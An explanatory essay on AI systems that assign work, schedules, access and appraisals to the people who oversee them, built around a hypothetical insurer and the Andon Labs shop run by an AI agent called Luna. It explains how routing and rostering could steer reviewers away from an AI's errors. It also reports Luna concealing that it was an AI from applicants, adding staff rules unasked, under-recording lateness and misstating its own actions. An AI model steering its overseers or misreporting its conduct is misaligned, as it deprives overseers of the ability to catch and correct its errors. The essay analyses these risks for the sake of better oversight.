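# Risks when an AI assigns tasks and permissions to the humans who oversee it

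## Overseers whose work is assigned by the AI they oversee

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of human oversight as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change how the system runs or undo what it has done. A radiologist who rereads scans that software has marked is an overseer, as is a hiring manager who reviews applicants whom software has scored low. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

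An overseer is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Someone has to decide when overseers work, which cases they review, which files they can open and how their performance is appraised. Software has begun to take over such decisions from human managers, and the software that manages the overseers can be the same software they check. An AI in that position influences its own inspection, which can suffer even if the AI has nothing like a motive to weaken it.

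At a hypothetical insurer, an AI decides 10,000 claims a week. Six human reviewers check 500 of those decisions and can overturn any that look wrong. The same AI draws up the reviewers' roster, assigns their cases and controls their access to the claim files.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Oversight exists to reduce risk, so Sterz and colleagues ask what a person needs in order to reduce it. They count an overseer as effective only if she meets all four of their conditions.

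Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. A control such as a stop button gives her this power only if it works. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking. At the insurer, a reviewer has causal power if claimants get paid when she overturns a refusal.

An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she could do about it and what would happen if she did. She can know enough and still be unsure about a good deal. The insurer's reviewer, for example, needs to see at least some of the bad decisions, along with the documents that show they are bad.

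An overseer has self-control if she can settle on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep takes this away, and boredom can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Finally, having fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. An overseer may instead be indifferent, have conflicting interests, or, hopefully rarely, want to do harm.

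All four conditions come in degrees, and higher-stakes settings call for more of each. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the insurer's queue never showed a reviewer the bad refusals, she lacked epistemic access, so on their account she was not responsible for missing them, even though her name is on the review log.

In the summer of 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, adopted the same four conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework from the seminar's discussions. It divides oversight into monitoring, which serves epistemic access, and intervention, which serves causal power. Monitoring works if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works if she is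 capable of acting and has a workable option with acceptable drawbacks. Capability includes skill, willingness and authority, and the paper explains authority as a matter of "access or permissions".

The framework also separates a task layer (the AI and the job it does) from an oversight layer (the people, tools and organisation that watch over it). Information flows from the task layer to the overseers, and interventions flow back. The insurer has added a flow of work instructions from the AI to the people in the oversight layer.

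Few companies would let an AI sign off its own decisions, but they can easily give it influence over its overseers without noticing, because setting a roster or a file permission looks like administration. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, says that training and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, although oversight cannot work without them.

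### Five powers over the people who check

A managing AI can hold five powers over overseers:

- Assigning tasks is deciding which person does which kind of work.
- Scheduling is deciding who works when, in what order and under what load.
- Setting access rights is deciding which records and controls a person can open, search or change.
- Routing is deciding which cases or alerts go to which person, and which go to no one.
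- Rewarding and punishing covers scores, bonuses, warnings, promotions and dismissals.

Assigning and routing overlap a little. Assigning puts a reviewer on storm claims for the month; routing picks the storm claims that she sees.

The table below shows how each power can weaken each condition. It draws on Sterz and colleagues' list of factors that help or hinder overseers, such as time pressure, exhaustion, expertise and role conflicts. The links between those factors and an AI's powers are inferences.

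| Power | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | She lacks the skill to correct this kind of error | She lacks the expertise to recognise it | Monotonous work wears down her attention | She also has to meet output targets for the work she checks |
| Scheduling | The time for stepping in runs out | She has too few minutes per case to read the file | She is tired | Exhaustion makes her stop caring |
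| Setting access rights | She cannot stop or reverse the decision | The records stay closed to her | – | – |
| Routing | The case reaches her after the harm is done | Faulty cases go to someone else, or to no one | Long runs of faultless cases dull her attention | – |
| Rewarding and punishing | Dismissal removes her altogether | A bonus for speed discourages her from opening the file | – | Overturning the AI costs her money or standing |

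Each of the powers affects epistemic access. Access rights affect the fewest conditions, but their effect is direct, since even a rested and well-motivated expert cannot check a record they are not allowed to open.

Sterz and colleagues also count preselecting cases as an aid to overseers, because a tool that sets aside the obviously sound decisions leaves people more time for the doubtful ones. This depends on the tool picking the right cases, and small technical choices can change which ones it picks. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, set up one language model in eight slightly different ways and had each version sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 topics. The versions were about equally accurate, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends an answer to a human for review if the model's score for it falls below 0.99. The rule flagged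 41.0% of answers in one version and 0.9% in another. In the version with the fewest flags, the unflagged answers agreed with human coders 68.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all its answers, so the rule had filtered out hardly any errors.

The experiment is limited because no reviewers took part and, in some versions, the procedure may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. Still, at the insurer's volume, those two percentages would mean sending either 4,100 or 90 claims a week to human review under the same review rule.

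There is less evidence on self-control and intentions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work tolerable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then gave them a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which in effect gave them some of the routing power. The tutors found the work more stimulating with the filter, but they still doubted whether it mattered. Eight tutors on one course are too few to settle much, and research of this kind is rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field made up mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

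### How the insurer's check fails

Suppose the insurer's AI wrongly refuses 100 storm damage claims in a week. If the company chose its 500 review cases at random, the reviewers would see five of the wrongful refusals on average, and they would have about a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one.

But the AI chooses which claims enter the queue, and the company has told it to keep turnaround short. Storm claims take a long time to review, so it includes few of them. The one reviewer who used to assess storm losses now works on motor claims, which have a backlog. She can no longer see surveyors' photographs, because a privacy rule restricts them to people assigned to property claims. The AI also scores reviewers on cases completed per hour, and an overturned refusal takes three times as long to write up as an approval.

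Each of these arrangements has a good reason, and a manager reviewing any one of them would probably leave it in place. But together they can reduce the chance of finding a bad refusal to almost zero.

Steering is any pattern in assignments, schedules, access or routing that lowers the chance of the AI's faults being found, whatever its cause. It may result from an error, such as a bug that labels storm claims as low-risk, or be a side effect of a target like short turnaround, as above. It may also be intentional, if the AI pursues some goal that an inspection would threaten. The right repair depends heavily on the cause, but the effect on the 100 policyholders is the same in every case.

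### Three neighbouring problems

Overseers can also fail because of the effects of the work itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise automation get less practice at the underlying task and become worse at spotting anything abnormal. They defer to the machine, and after enough requests for approval they stop reading what they approve. Some of the newer evidence in this position paper is preliminary or self-reported, but the paper builds on decades of research into automation.

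The insurer would face this problem even if a human drew up the roster, but a managing AI makes it harder to fix. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts, reviewers with the right expertise, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the insurer, the AI controls nearly all of these. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could time its actions to escape notice. The insurer's AI would not need to predict this, because it chooses what goes into the overseer's queue.

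The checker may also be another AI, which may share the first system's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as capability rises. A human reviewer is valuable partly because her mistakes are likely to differ from the AI's, but this advantage is wasted if the AI steers her away from the files that contain errors.

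The third related topic is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers. The OECD defines it broadly, as technology that fully or partially automates the traditional tasks of human managers. Most discussion of it concerns workers' pay, stress and privacy. When software sends a courier on a bad route, the courier and perhaps the customer suffer, but finding faults in the software was never the courier's job. If the insurer's AI plans a reviewer's week badly, it harms her too, and the company also loses part of its check on 10,000 decisions.

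### Two hard cases

Suppose the insurer's AI only suggests a roster, and a supervisor approves it every Friday without reading it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, a person whose approval is required before anything happens, from a switch, a person who can redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself. The supervisor is a gate and formally holds the power. But Baum and Laux add that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it, and Faas and colleagues write that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

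This case is therefore an example of the problem, because the AI decides the schedule and the supervisor only signs it. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people such as app-based couriers, draws a similar boundary, with a definition that includes systems used "to take or support" decisions about workers. An approval rate of 100% would not by itself prove that the AI holds the power, since good rosters also deserve approval. Stronger evidence would be whether the supervisor could have spotted a bad one. She would need to know, for instance, which kinds of claim each reviewer had seen that month, and a list of names and shifts would not include that.

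Now suppose the insurer buys its rostering software from a different company, so that one AI manages the people who oversee another. This is often safer, because hiding the claims AI's errors does nothing to protect the rostering software. But the two products may be less independent than the separate contracts suggest. They may run on the same underlying model, and even if they do not, their errors may coincide. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found that failures across 38 models were correlated. The correlation was about half as strong among the pairs whose outputs differed most in structure as among the most similar pairs, but it remained above chance. The tests used benchmark questions, so applying the result to rosters is a guess, though a reasonable one. If both systems underrate storm claims, the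 claims AI could wrongly refuse them and the rostering software could leave them out of the review queue.

A more ordinary link between the two systems is the data they share. If the rostering software uses the claims AI's confidence scores to decide which cases need a human, the claims AI still indirectly chooses which of its cases are inspected. Someone also has to oversee the rostering software. If only the six reviewers it schedules are in a position to notice a bad roster, the insurer has the original problem again, because the rostering software manages its own overseers.

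## Algorithmic management and AI managers at work today

The insurer is invented, but many companies already leave parts of a manager's job to software. In a typical warehouse, each worker carries a scanner that logs every item and the time it was scanned. A program compares the worker's pace with an expected rate. The scanner also shows the worker which shelf to go to next. Each worker gets a rating at the end of the week, and a low one may lead to a warning or fewer shifts.

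In most algorithmic management, a rule or model takes in data about the work and produces an instruction, a rating or a sanction. It can be as simple as a threshold that someone set years ago, or it can be a model trained on the records of past workers. Only some firms have a human confirm the sanction.

### Six mechanisms of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of the research, describes six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct work by restricting and recommending, evaluate it by recording and rating, and discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. The right-hand column below applies each of the six to a claims reviewer at the insurer.

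| Mechanism | What the software does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Limits what a worker can see or do | She can open only the files in her queue |
| Recommending | Suggests the choice the employer prefers | The screen suggests upholding the refusal |
| Recording | Logs what the worker does, often continuously | The system stores how long she spends on each file and which documents she opens |
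| Rating | Turns those logs, or other people's opinions, into a score | She gets a weekly score for cases per hour |
| Replacing | Removes low scorers and brings in substitutes | She loses her post to a quicker reviewer |
| Rewarding | Gives high scorers more pay, better work or better hours | The quickest reviewers choose their shifts first |

These mechanisms only partly match the five powers over overseers. For example, restricting covers both access rights and routing, while replacing and rewarding together make up the power to reward and punish. Recording is not one of the five powers, because logging a reviewer's work does not by itself change what she finds, but it does give the AI a detailed picture of how she inspects. If the log shows that she never opens surveyors' photographs for claims under $2,000, an AI that also routes claims has the data to predict which of its errors she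 would miss. It could then send those claims to a colleague more likely to catch the errors, or send more of them to her.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithmic control is more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than older forms such as the foreman or the assembly line. Opacity is probably the most troublesome for oversight. A reviewer who stops receiving storm claims may not know that anything has changed, let alone why. De Stefano (2025), writing on labour law, similarly argues that these systems amplify employers' powers and embed them in automated processes that are hard to scrutinise or contest. De Stefano also describes a paradox in which the technology simultaneously augments and disempowers managers as well as workers.

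### How common it is

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results of an OECD survey of employers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90% of the American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% across the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

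Many of the managers who answered thought the tools had improved their decisions. The managers also had worries, including unclear accountability, software whose logic they could not easily follow, and too little protection for workers' health.

These percentages are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as a user if it has a single tool, even one that does not involve AI, so a shop with a simple rostering program counts the same as a warehouse that times every movement. The answers also come from managers, who may see the tools more favourably than the people they manage do. Algorithmic management is clearly common in these countries, but the survey gives no count of workers who are managed by the same software they are supposed to check, so how often this happens is unknown.

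### Assistants, arbiters and managers

An AI can work as an assistant, such as a spell-checker, whose suggestions a person can ignore. It can also be an arbiter that judges her work, or a manager that decides what she does next. ClueBot, a program that looked for vandalism on Wikipedia, was an arbiter because it evaluated volunteers' edits and sometimes overruled them.

Researchers studied how Wikipedia's volunteers came to accept ClueBot, which at the time was catching about 70% of vandalism. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders during the bot's approval process (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). When contributors objected to the bot's judgments, the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Thatcher, one of the researchers, called the process a "bot-human-bot negotiation".

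This case is encouraging, but the editors had an advantage that the insurer's reviewers lack. ClueBot could undo an edit, but it had no control over which editors joined the debate about it or when they were free to take part. If it had also assigned the editors' work, it could have kept its most knowledgeable critics busy elsewhere, even by accident.

A worker with an AI manager would need at least what Wikipedia's editors won, a limit on the machine's authority and a way to contest its decisions. Her complaint would also need to reach a person whose work the AI does not assign.

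### An AI manager in a San Francisco shop

In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, with an AI agent named Luna as its manager. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools such as email and a payment card. Andon Labs tests how such systems behave when they run businesses, and had previously put them in charge of vending machines.

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs rented the premises for three years and instructed the AI manager Luna to run a profitable shop there. Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Customers paid by picking up a corded phone and telling Luna what they wanted to buy.

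NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that Luna wrote the job advertisement, received over 100 applications, interviewed around 20 people and hired two. It did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When someone at Andon Labs questioned this, Luna replied that mentioning it in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". The Next Web adds that Luna made some offers after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

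Luna could also examine still images from a security camera. It once observed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and then tightened the staff handbook's rules on phone use. In Kellogg and colleagues' terms, recording had led to restricting, apparently without a human asking for either. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC News that the episode "feels dystopian".

### The late employee

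Luna was much less strict about attendance. Its handbook provided for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that one worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna routinely forgave it.

Andon Labs says this happened because the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to store older material elsewhere and look it up when needed, which Luna did not do with the handbook.

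The most detailed account of the record-keeping is second-hand, from TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. It reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one of the 17 shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Anyone who checked Luna's management from the formal record would have concluded that the worker was late for 26% of shifts, rather than the actual 74%. The six recorded late arrivals were still twice the handbook's threshold for a written warning, if they fell within 30 days.

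Andon Labs' staff eventually told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the worker was right for the job. Luna found the handbook but proposed only a warning. After a researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal discussions, including a written warning, Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal. It cited the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

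Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna had advised that it was best done in conversation, which meant a person had to do it.

The press accounts disagree on several details:

- **The model.** The Next Web writes that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Star and TechFeed give Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic. NBC News had reported Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April, so Andon Labs probably changed the model before the dismissal in August, and The Next Web probably repeated the older information.
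- **The first proposal.** TechFeed describes it as a verbal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers, then decided to fire* both describe it as a formal one.
- **Earlier warnings.** The Next Web and Ynetnews report that Luna had spent months issuing escalating warnings and arranging extra training. But TechFeed also cites an earlier write-up by Andon Labs on Luna and Mona, the agent that runs its café in Stockholm. In that write-up, the two agents had not issued a single warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The warnings may have come later, or Andon Labs' own staff may have given them.

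All the accounts agree that Luna recommended dismissal only after humans prompted it. This matters more than the "first firing" in the headlines, because it means the people above Luna noticed a failure it had not reported. They could notice it because they had a way to learn about the lateness other than Luna's formal record.

### How other models handled the same case

Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven AI models. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. After a user on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not fire the worker either, Andon Labs tested it, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

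Three runs are too few to rank individual models. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Likewise, a model as reluctant as GPT-4o would have about a 51% chance of never recommending dismissal in three runs, so GPT-5.6 Terra's result may not mean it was more lenient than GPT-4o. The overall trend is more believable than any one model's result, though it also rests on a single scenario.

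Petersson concluded that Luna had not been especially harsh, since a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. But Petersson also warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". If that is right, companies should not assume that future AI managers will be as lenient as Luna.

The search for a replacement also went badly. The leading applicant's record raised several concerns, yet the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays, treating frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed worker's behaviour, they chose to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna itself could not reach any of the referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get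 the job.

An employer that uses an AI to recruit the people who will oversee it could have the same problem. Luna and the other models could weigh references, but mostly did so only after a human told them what to worry about. Andon Labs knew what to tell them because it had just dealt with a bad hire. A company recruiting claims reviewers for the first time would not have that experience to draw on.

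### Luna's rosters

Luna also set staff schedules and made some basic mistakes. Moneywise reports that it failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day. In The Next Web's account, Luna lost the rota and then emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. According to TechFeed, it also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. Luna and Mona together received 26 requests for time off and approved them all.

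An AI that approves every request for time off would be at worst a nuisance in a shop, but at the insurer it could leave nobody on duty who can assess storm damage.

One of the errors affected an employee of Andon Labs, the company behind Luna. Moneywise reports that Luna scheduled her to be at the store early on a Sunday, when she was not due to work. According to a fuller account by NBC News, Luna had arranged for AT&T to deliver a router and asked the employee, Leah Stamm, to come in at 8 a.m. the next day to set it up, without checking whether she was free. So this was a request to run an errand at short notice rather than a shift on the staff rota.

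Stamm had been Luna's main human contact while the shop was being set up, and she worked for the company that supervised it, so the Sunday request is a small, real example of an AI assigning work to the people who oversee it. There is no sign that the request kept Stamm from noticing anything, and she was free to tell reporters about it. But waiting for a router leaves a supervisor less time to check the AI.

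Andon Labs was already short of staff time for oversight in its earlier work with vending machines. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that staff could follow almost every customer interaction but could not keep up with all the text the agents produced, so the company added other language models to watch the agents. If it supervises the shop in a similar way, human attention is the hardest part of the system to replace, and Luna was able to make demands on it.

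Permissions also caused trouble in June, when two mental health researchers, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised staff to do so. After about two weeks of emails, the pair received two mugs, which arrived broken. The employee knew what was wrong and was willing to help, but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

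### Who could overrule Luna

Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employed the shop's workers. According to Fortune (2026), they had guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though it added "for now". Andon Labs staff approved significant purchases and reviewed the dismissal. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

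Luna made most everyday decisions. *On Running a Real Business*, posted under Luna's name less than two weeks after the opening, listed staff schedules among the dozens of things Luna decided each day, mostly without human input. The post mentioned changes to employees' schedules that no human had approved first. When Luna got stuck, it asked for help from the humans above it, whom it called "the Board". The answer to whether Luna could fire people was "technically yes".

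An AI's description of its own powers is weak evidence, and Luna's was less reliable than most. Luna had told NBC News that it signed the lease, which a human did, and that it had ordered tea for the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Its account of the schedules is easier to believe, because a person who checked the roster in advance would probably have noticed that nobody was scheduled to work on the second day.

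If so, humans checked the dismissal closely and the rosters hardly at all. That division is sensible for a shop, since losing a job does far more harm than an awkward shift. An employer whose workers also oversee the AI would need to reconsider it. People will probably question the removal of a good reviewer, but a year of shifts that keep her away from the difficult claims could weaken oversight just as much, and nobody would discuss it.

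Luna did not come across as a powerful boss either. A part-time employee who had worked at the shop from the start told Pirate Wires that the work was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. He confirmed the dismissal but was not unsettled by it, and he worried more about the shop's failure to make money.

His comments are valuable because most of what the public knows about the case comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup. The company has since announced that it is opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). However, the write-ups include much that is unflattering to Luna, and a company that only wanted to advertise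 its AI manager would probably not have disclosed that it lost its own rulebook.

None of these cases shows an AI using a roster to hide evidence from its overseers. The closest is the omission of 11 late arrivals from Luna's formal record, probably because of a lost handbook. Luna scheduled the people who sold candles and books, while the people who checked Luna worked for Andon Labs and, apart from an occasional Sunday errand, did not depend on Luna for their hours.

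## Scheduling and workload: when inspectors look and how closely

Luna's rostering mistakes left a shop without staff for a day. Rosters for inspectors also matter because even an honest inspector finds more or less depending on when she inspects and how much she has already inspected that day. The best measurements of this come from inspections of restaurant kitchens.

### Twelve thousand kitchen visits

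Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. Eighty-six inspectors visited 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses between 2007 and 2015. The records give the start and end time of each visit, so the researchers could reconstruct each inspector's day.

Inspectors need evidence to cite a violation, so they may miss violations but can hardly make them up. Inspectors confirmed this in interviews, so Ibanez and Toffel treat a drop in citations as a sign that inspectors are missing more violations.

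Because some kitchens are dirtier than others and some inspectors are stricter, the researchers compared each inspector's results at the same premises on different occasions. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts, with a separate baseline for each pair of inspector and premises. They also adjusted for the time of day, the month and year, the type of inspection, the inspector's experience and the number of earlier inspections at that address.

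Inspectors had little freedom to visit the worst kitchens first and leave the clean ones for the afternoon, because each covered a set territory, worked through due dates and grouped nearby premises to save travel. Ibanez and Toffel also compared each kitchen's previous result with its place in the inspector's day. A kitchen with 2.5 more violations at its last inspection came, on average, 0.02 places later, a trivial difference in the wrong direction to explain the results. The inspectors also didn't think that kitchens get cleaner as the day goes on. Many violations, such as bad labelling or a faulty sink, don't change during the day.

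In the 2017 paper, inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. They cited 5.07% fewer when a visit was at risk of running past their usual finishing time, a risk the researchers estimated from the length of the previous inspection at the same premises. On these visits, inspectors found violations at about their normal hourly rate but left sooner. Ibanez and Toffel conclude that the inspectors wanted to get home on time, and that tiredness was probably not the cause.

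Each violation an inspector cited at one kitchen also raised her count at the next by 1.51%. If the first kitchen had clearly got worse since its last inspection, she cited 8% more violations at the second, while a clear improvement made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that a bad kitchen worsens an inspector's mood and leads her to expect more violations. If claims reviewers react the same way, an AI could make a wrongful refusal slightly harder to spot by placing it after 20 sound decisions.

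### The published version and its 11%

Ibanez and Toffel revised the study before publishing it in a journal as *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). They measured fatigue by the hours an inspector had already spent inspecting instead of counting her visits, as they had in the working paper. The figures below for the published version come from its abstract and from the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*.

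| | 2017 working paper | 2020 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Work already done that day | 3.15% fewer citations per earlier inspection | 3.73% fewer per earlier hour of inspecting |
| Visit likely to outlast the shift | 5.07% fewer | 5.0% fewer |
| Critical violations (those most likely to cause illness) | No clear effect of either | 2.86% fewer per earlier hour, on weak evidence; no clear effect of overrunning |
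| Estimated gain in detection | About 4.5% from removing both daily effects | 11% from removing both daily effects and doubling the effects of the previous visit |

The 4.5% is calculated from the working paper's estimate that inspectors would find 109,140 more violations per million inspections than the 2.42 million they find now.

Roughly half of the 11% probably comes from doubling the extra vigilance that follows a bad kitchen, which a manager could hardly do by changing the order of visits, so the figure should not be read as the gain from better rosters. Every kitchen is the previous stop for some other kitchen, so a new order mostly changes which kitchens get the extra vigilance. A scheduler therefore can't easily make reviewers more alert overall, but it can influence which cases they are alert for, and that is enough to steer them.

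The daily effects are easier to remove. NACCHO's *The Impact of Food Safety Inspectors' Schedules and Violations*, a notice from an association of American local health departments, passes on a recommendation to limit inspectors to one or two inspections a day. This would be expensive, since inspectors made three or more visits on 42% of their inspection days, according to counts in the supplement. In the working paper, Ibanez and Toffel advise managers to pilot a cap and weigh its benefits against the added labour costs.

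The two daily effects can also fall on the same visit. As an illustration, take the 2017 figures and suppose that they multiply. An inspector's fourth visit of the day comes after three others, and this one threatens to overrun:

0.9685 × 0.9685 × 0.9685 × 0.9493 ≈ 0.86

The inspector would cite about 14% fewer violations than on a first visit with time to spare. Ibanez and Toffel did not separately measure the combination of a later visit and a likely overrun. The drop may be larger when a visit is likely to end more than an hour and a half late, since the supplement's estimates imply about 10% fewer citations from overrunning alone in those cases.

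### Minutes per case

The insurer's six reviewers each work 35 hours a week, or 12,600 minutes in total. With 500 cases to review in a week, they have about 25 minutes per case. If the AI sends them 1,500 cases, they have about eight minutes per case, even with no meetings or breaks.

The company has tripled its oversight, measured by the number of cases sent for review. If those cases are a random sample, reviewers now receive about 15 of the week's 100 wrongful refusals instead of about five. They will find more than before unless the share they catch falls by two thirds or more.

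Suppose the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 20%. They used to catch four a week, and now they catch three and approve another 12. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that institutions observe and respond only to the errors that reviewers detect. The insurer's managers would see the recorded error rate in reviewed cases fall from 0.8% to 0.2% and might think the AI had improved, although its actual error rate had not changed.

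Whether the catch rate would fall that far depends on the work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts containing planted errors against company accounts, but could look up only a limited number of lines per draft. It caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. Checking many cases briefly can therefore catch more errors than checking a few thoroughly. If every draft had one error, nine lookups spread over nine drafts would catch nearly three errors on average, while nine lookups on a single draft would catch one.

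But the checker was a machine, and a single line could settle the matter. Checking a storm claim is different if the reviewer needs most of her eight minutes to work out what the policyholder is claiming.

At the United States patent office, each promotion cuts the time an examiner has for an application by 10 to 15%, and the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after a promotion. According to a review of their research in the online law journal Jotwell, the extra patents seem to contain more mistakes, judging by later challenges and the decisions of foreign patent offices.

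A promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so time pressure may not explain the whole effect. Hurried examiners were more likely to grant a bad patent than to refuse a good one, perhaps because they must find and explain a reason to refuse. The insurer's reviewers face a similar choice, since overturning a refusal takes them longer than upholding it. When time is short, they will probably uphold more of the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones.

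Giving reviewers more time can save more money than it costs. According to Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that extra examination effort would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs. The insurer would find it hard to make the same calculation, because it isn't charged for the refusals its reviewers should have caught. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this point can come long before anything visibly fails.

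### Formal and real authority

A reviewer with eight minutes per case can overturn any decision, but that right may mean little in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate have several possible projects and don't know which are good. The superior learns which are good with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice could be much worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

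The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose e is 0.9, as it might be for an AI that has read every file. If the superior is informed 60% of the time (E = 0.6), the subordinate has real authority in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of cases. If her workload grows and E falls to 0.2, the subordinate's share doubles to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

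How much she loses depends on how far their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole give the superior a payoff of B from her own preferred project and an average of αB from the subordinate's, where α is at most 1. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The fall in E lowers her expected payoff from 0.94B to 0.88B when α is 0.95, and from 0.78B to 0.56B when α is 0.5. A company that trusts its AI will be thinking of the first case, but a reviewer has to read files to find out which case she is in.

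Superiors in the model choose how much to investigate, and they investigate less when they trust the subordinate more. They are also more likely to approve without looking when they are overloaded or face urgent deadlines. At the insurer, the AI is the subordinate, and it strongly influences E because it sets the number of cases and the deadlines.

In the model, a self-interested subordinate gains by withholding information that would help the superior investigate whenever β, the share of his own best outcome that he can expect if she gets her way, is smaller than e. With e at 0.9, he would prefer her to stay less informed unless their interests agree almost completely. An AI with no stake in the outcome would have no such motive, but its real authority would still grow if its schedules left reviewers short of time.

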